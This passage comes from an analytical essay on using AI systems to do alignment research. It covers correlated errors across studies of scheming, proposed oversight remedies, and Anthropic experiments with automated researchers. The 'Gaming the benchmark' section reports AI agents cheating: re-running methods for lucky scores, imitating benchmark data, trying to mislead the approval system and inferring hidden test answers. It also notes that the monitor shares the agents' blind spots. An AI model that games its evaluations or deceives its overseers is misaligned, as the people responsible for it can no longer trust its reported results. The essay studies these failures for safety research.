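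AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI system could name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being studied. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. AI systems can also produce more studies than people have time to read, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Finally, errors in different studies may have the same cause. Copies of one model share their training, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field share methods and assumptions. Research done by humans has the last two problems, but a field in which one model does most of the research has all three.

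### Ten studies worth little more than one

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system is scheming. It commissions studies that always give a reassuring result if the system is safe, and give one half the time if it is scheming. Ten studies all come back reassuring. If *q* is the probability that all ten would miss a scheming system, the remaining risk is

$$P(\text{scheming} \mid \text{ten reassuring studies}) = \frac{0.2\,q}{0.2\,q + 0.8}$$

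If the studies fail independently, *q* is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the risk falls to 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that there is a 40% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every study miss scheming. If the theory is right, each study misses a scheming system one time in six. A single study still has a 50% chance of missing a scheming system, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. But the chance that all ten miss it is now 0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)¹⁰, or about 0.4.

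| Number of reassuring studies | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if all rely on one theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 9.1% |

The last nine studies lower the risk by only two percentage points. A company that treated them as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 370. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers. In their example, ten papers all assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants behave like people.

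Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. That number follows from the formula for averaging judges' errors in the section on AI judges. If *n* estimates are equally precise and any two have errors that correlate at $\rho$, they are worth

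$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. In the example, any two studies' misses correlate at 0.67, so ten studies are worth about 1.4, and even a thousand would be worth no more than 1.5. The match is rough because the formula concerns averages of numerical estimates, while these studies give yes-or-no answers.

The company can't detect the problem by counting how many studies agree, because ten independent studies of a safe system would also agree. It could run all ten on a model deliberately trained to scheme and see whether they fail together. That would reveal some shared errors, but only if the trained model schemes the way a real one would. Bowkis and colleagues add that correlations can change suddenly, because a new ability may undermine every study that assumed the system lacked it.

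### The proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better-trained reviewers and clearer presentation will be enough. They want AI systems that reliably do tasks that are hard to supervise, and discuss two ways to get them, neither of which is ready.

One approach is to train a system on related tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For instance, a system that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the system will learn from bad measurements. People also can't confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task.

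The other is *scalable oversight*, which includes debate and other methods that break a hard judgement into easier ones. Experts may still disagree on some of the smaller judgements. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine the answers when their errors are correlated, and a safety assessment depends on that step.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting true answers from a model when people can't supply them. Some methods learned from easy questions, and others used no human answers. On a set of political claims, most methods picked up each claim's political leaning rather than its truth, although the instructions were to judge truth. In a test that mixed mathematics with political opinions, one method marked every liberal answer as correct.

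No method reliably handled all the difficulties, though combining methods sometimes helped. The tests left out several approaches, including further training of the whole model. Canavan and colleagues warn that people may not notice when these methods fail, because they would use them where they have no answers to check against.

Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose experiments on problems with known answers. Researchers could use tasks that are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for a specialist, who can provide the answer, or projects that finished after a model's training data ended. One team could use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tried to find them. To study how well AI systems combine evidence, researchers could ask them to forecast sets of events known to be correlated.

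In a less familiar proposal, *compactification*, an AI system would replace a large body of research with a few new studies. The replacement would be judged by how well a second system could predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. People could read the few studies properly and would have fewer correlations between studies to work out. A faithful replacement would retain any false assumption shared across the original research, but a reader might be more likely to notice it in five papers than in five hundred.

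### Whether safety research is like other science

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, they check whether a number has improved. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, they interpret experiments and test predictions based on their interpretations. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

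Carlsmith considers much alignment research normal science. Researchers found, for example, that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways. Others can repeat that experiment, propose an explanation and test it on another model. People have a good record of judging such work, and experiments on software run much faster than experiments on animals or patients.

He expects automated experiments to help with conceptual research too, by showing which methods work for checking it. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps people find them.

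These proposals closely resemble the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues want, and Carlsmith accepts much of their argument. He regards a safety assessment as partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk, and he notes that a company may not get a second try. His optimism depends on the assumption that building a trustworthy AI researcher at the level of the best human experts requires no major conceptual advance, and he is cautious about that assumption. Experiments can show that a checking method works on questions with known answers, but people would still have to judge whether it works for deciding whether to deploy.

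In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argues from recent experience at Anthropic that alignment increasingly looks solvable. The company audits its models by having one AI system try to provoke misbehaviour while another judges the result. By this measure, its models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and fairly simple additions to their training nearly eliminated harmful behaviour by AI agents. Leike thinks people need only build an AI researcher they can trust that is as good as they are. People could still understand its work, and it could then work out how to align more capable systems.

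Leike also writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what today's models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria but made little progress. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic staff, likewise describes most current models as fairly well aligned. The dispute is therefore mostly about what happens when people can no longer understand the models' work.

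Leike suggests making up for a model's poor research judgement by letting it try many ideas and then asking it to replicate the most interesting results many times. But a model that repeats its own work will usually make the same assumptions each time. A commenter on his post raises a similar objection, that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. People who still read the important results could change the model's instructions to correct a shared error, but only if they recognised it as an error.

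### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the largest test so far of AI systems doing part of this work. The study targets ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. It cites Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for choosing them, since a benchmark, rather than a fallible reviewer, determines whether a fix works.

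For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip, and a run could last 48 hours. The agents saw their scores and one another's results, but not the benchmark questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

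$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced misbehaviour in longer conversations with an AI auditor.

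The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods may therefore have improved safety partly by making the models less useful.

Twenty-eight safety researchers, each with up to eight hours, proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The conditions favoured the AI, because people could not revise their methods after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic compares the 85% of the gap closed by the AI's best methods with the 20% closed on average by the human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the AI's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which is a much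 smaller lead.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This test comes closest to the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to score better on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, so that figure may overstate how well the training would do on a new test.

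The agents also proposed very similar methods. For flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, and for seeking power, 95% came from one family of methods. This similarity does little harm when researchers can test the technique on a benchmark. But if people had to judge methods by how many agents recommended them, the agreement would be nearly worthless as evidence.

### Gaming the benchmark

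An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent re-ran an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved trying to mislead the system that approved proposals, with some attempts in more than one group. None of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported as their best. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

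There was more gaming in an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as people may one day have to train systems more capable than themselves using only their own. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods reached 0.23.

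Some agents selected runs that had scored well by luck, and some worked out hidden test answers from changes in their scores. On a mathematics task, agents found that the most common answer was often right, so they hardly needed the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

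Even with a benchmark, somebody therefore has to notice when a high score doesn't mean what it should, as Wen and colleagues did. The August study added unseen benchmarks and monitors, and its results held up better. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour may have no benchmark, and that some may appear only when a system works for days. Their results show that AI can fix problems people know how to measure. Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry that a system could score well on every available measurement and still be unsafe.

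### What carries over from research ideas and business plans

Choosing which safety experiments to fund is much like choosing among the manager's ten proposals, so the evidence from the Stanford studies applies almost directly. Experts may overrate AI-written ideas, and their scores may barely predict which ideas will work. A laboratory can also correct its mistakes in the same way, by running small trials and comparing the results with the ratings.

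Reviewers deciding whether to deploy a system see completed experiments instead of proposals, so the fall in scores between proposals and finished projects is a poor guide to how far they might overrate a safety assessment. But they don't know whether the results will hold for a more capable system in new situations. The Nigerian business-plan judges, whose scores did not predict profits, faced a similar difficulty. Their failure is a reason to distrust confident forecasts about deployment, but it can't show how often those forecasts would be wrong.

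Most of the manager's protections also become weaker. A limited release works like a pilot, but a system may behave differently once it has more power or more people rely on it. The manager can learn from her records how much she overrates a source, but a company has few comparable cases to learn from because it releases only a few major systems a year, each different from the last.

She can also make money from plans that usually fail, provided the successes pay for the failures. A company deciding whether to release a potentially catastrophic system needs the risk to be very low, and low risks are hard to confirm from experience. If *n* similar and independent cases pass without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

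$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Confirming a risk below 0.1% in this way would take about 3,000 safe releases of comparable systems. No company will have such a record, so any claim of a risk that low has to rest on indirect studies and on somebody's judgement of how correlated those studies' errors are.
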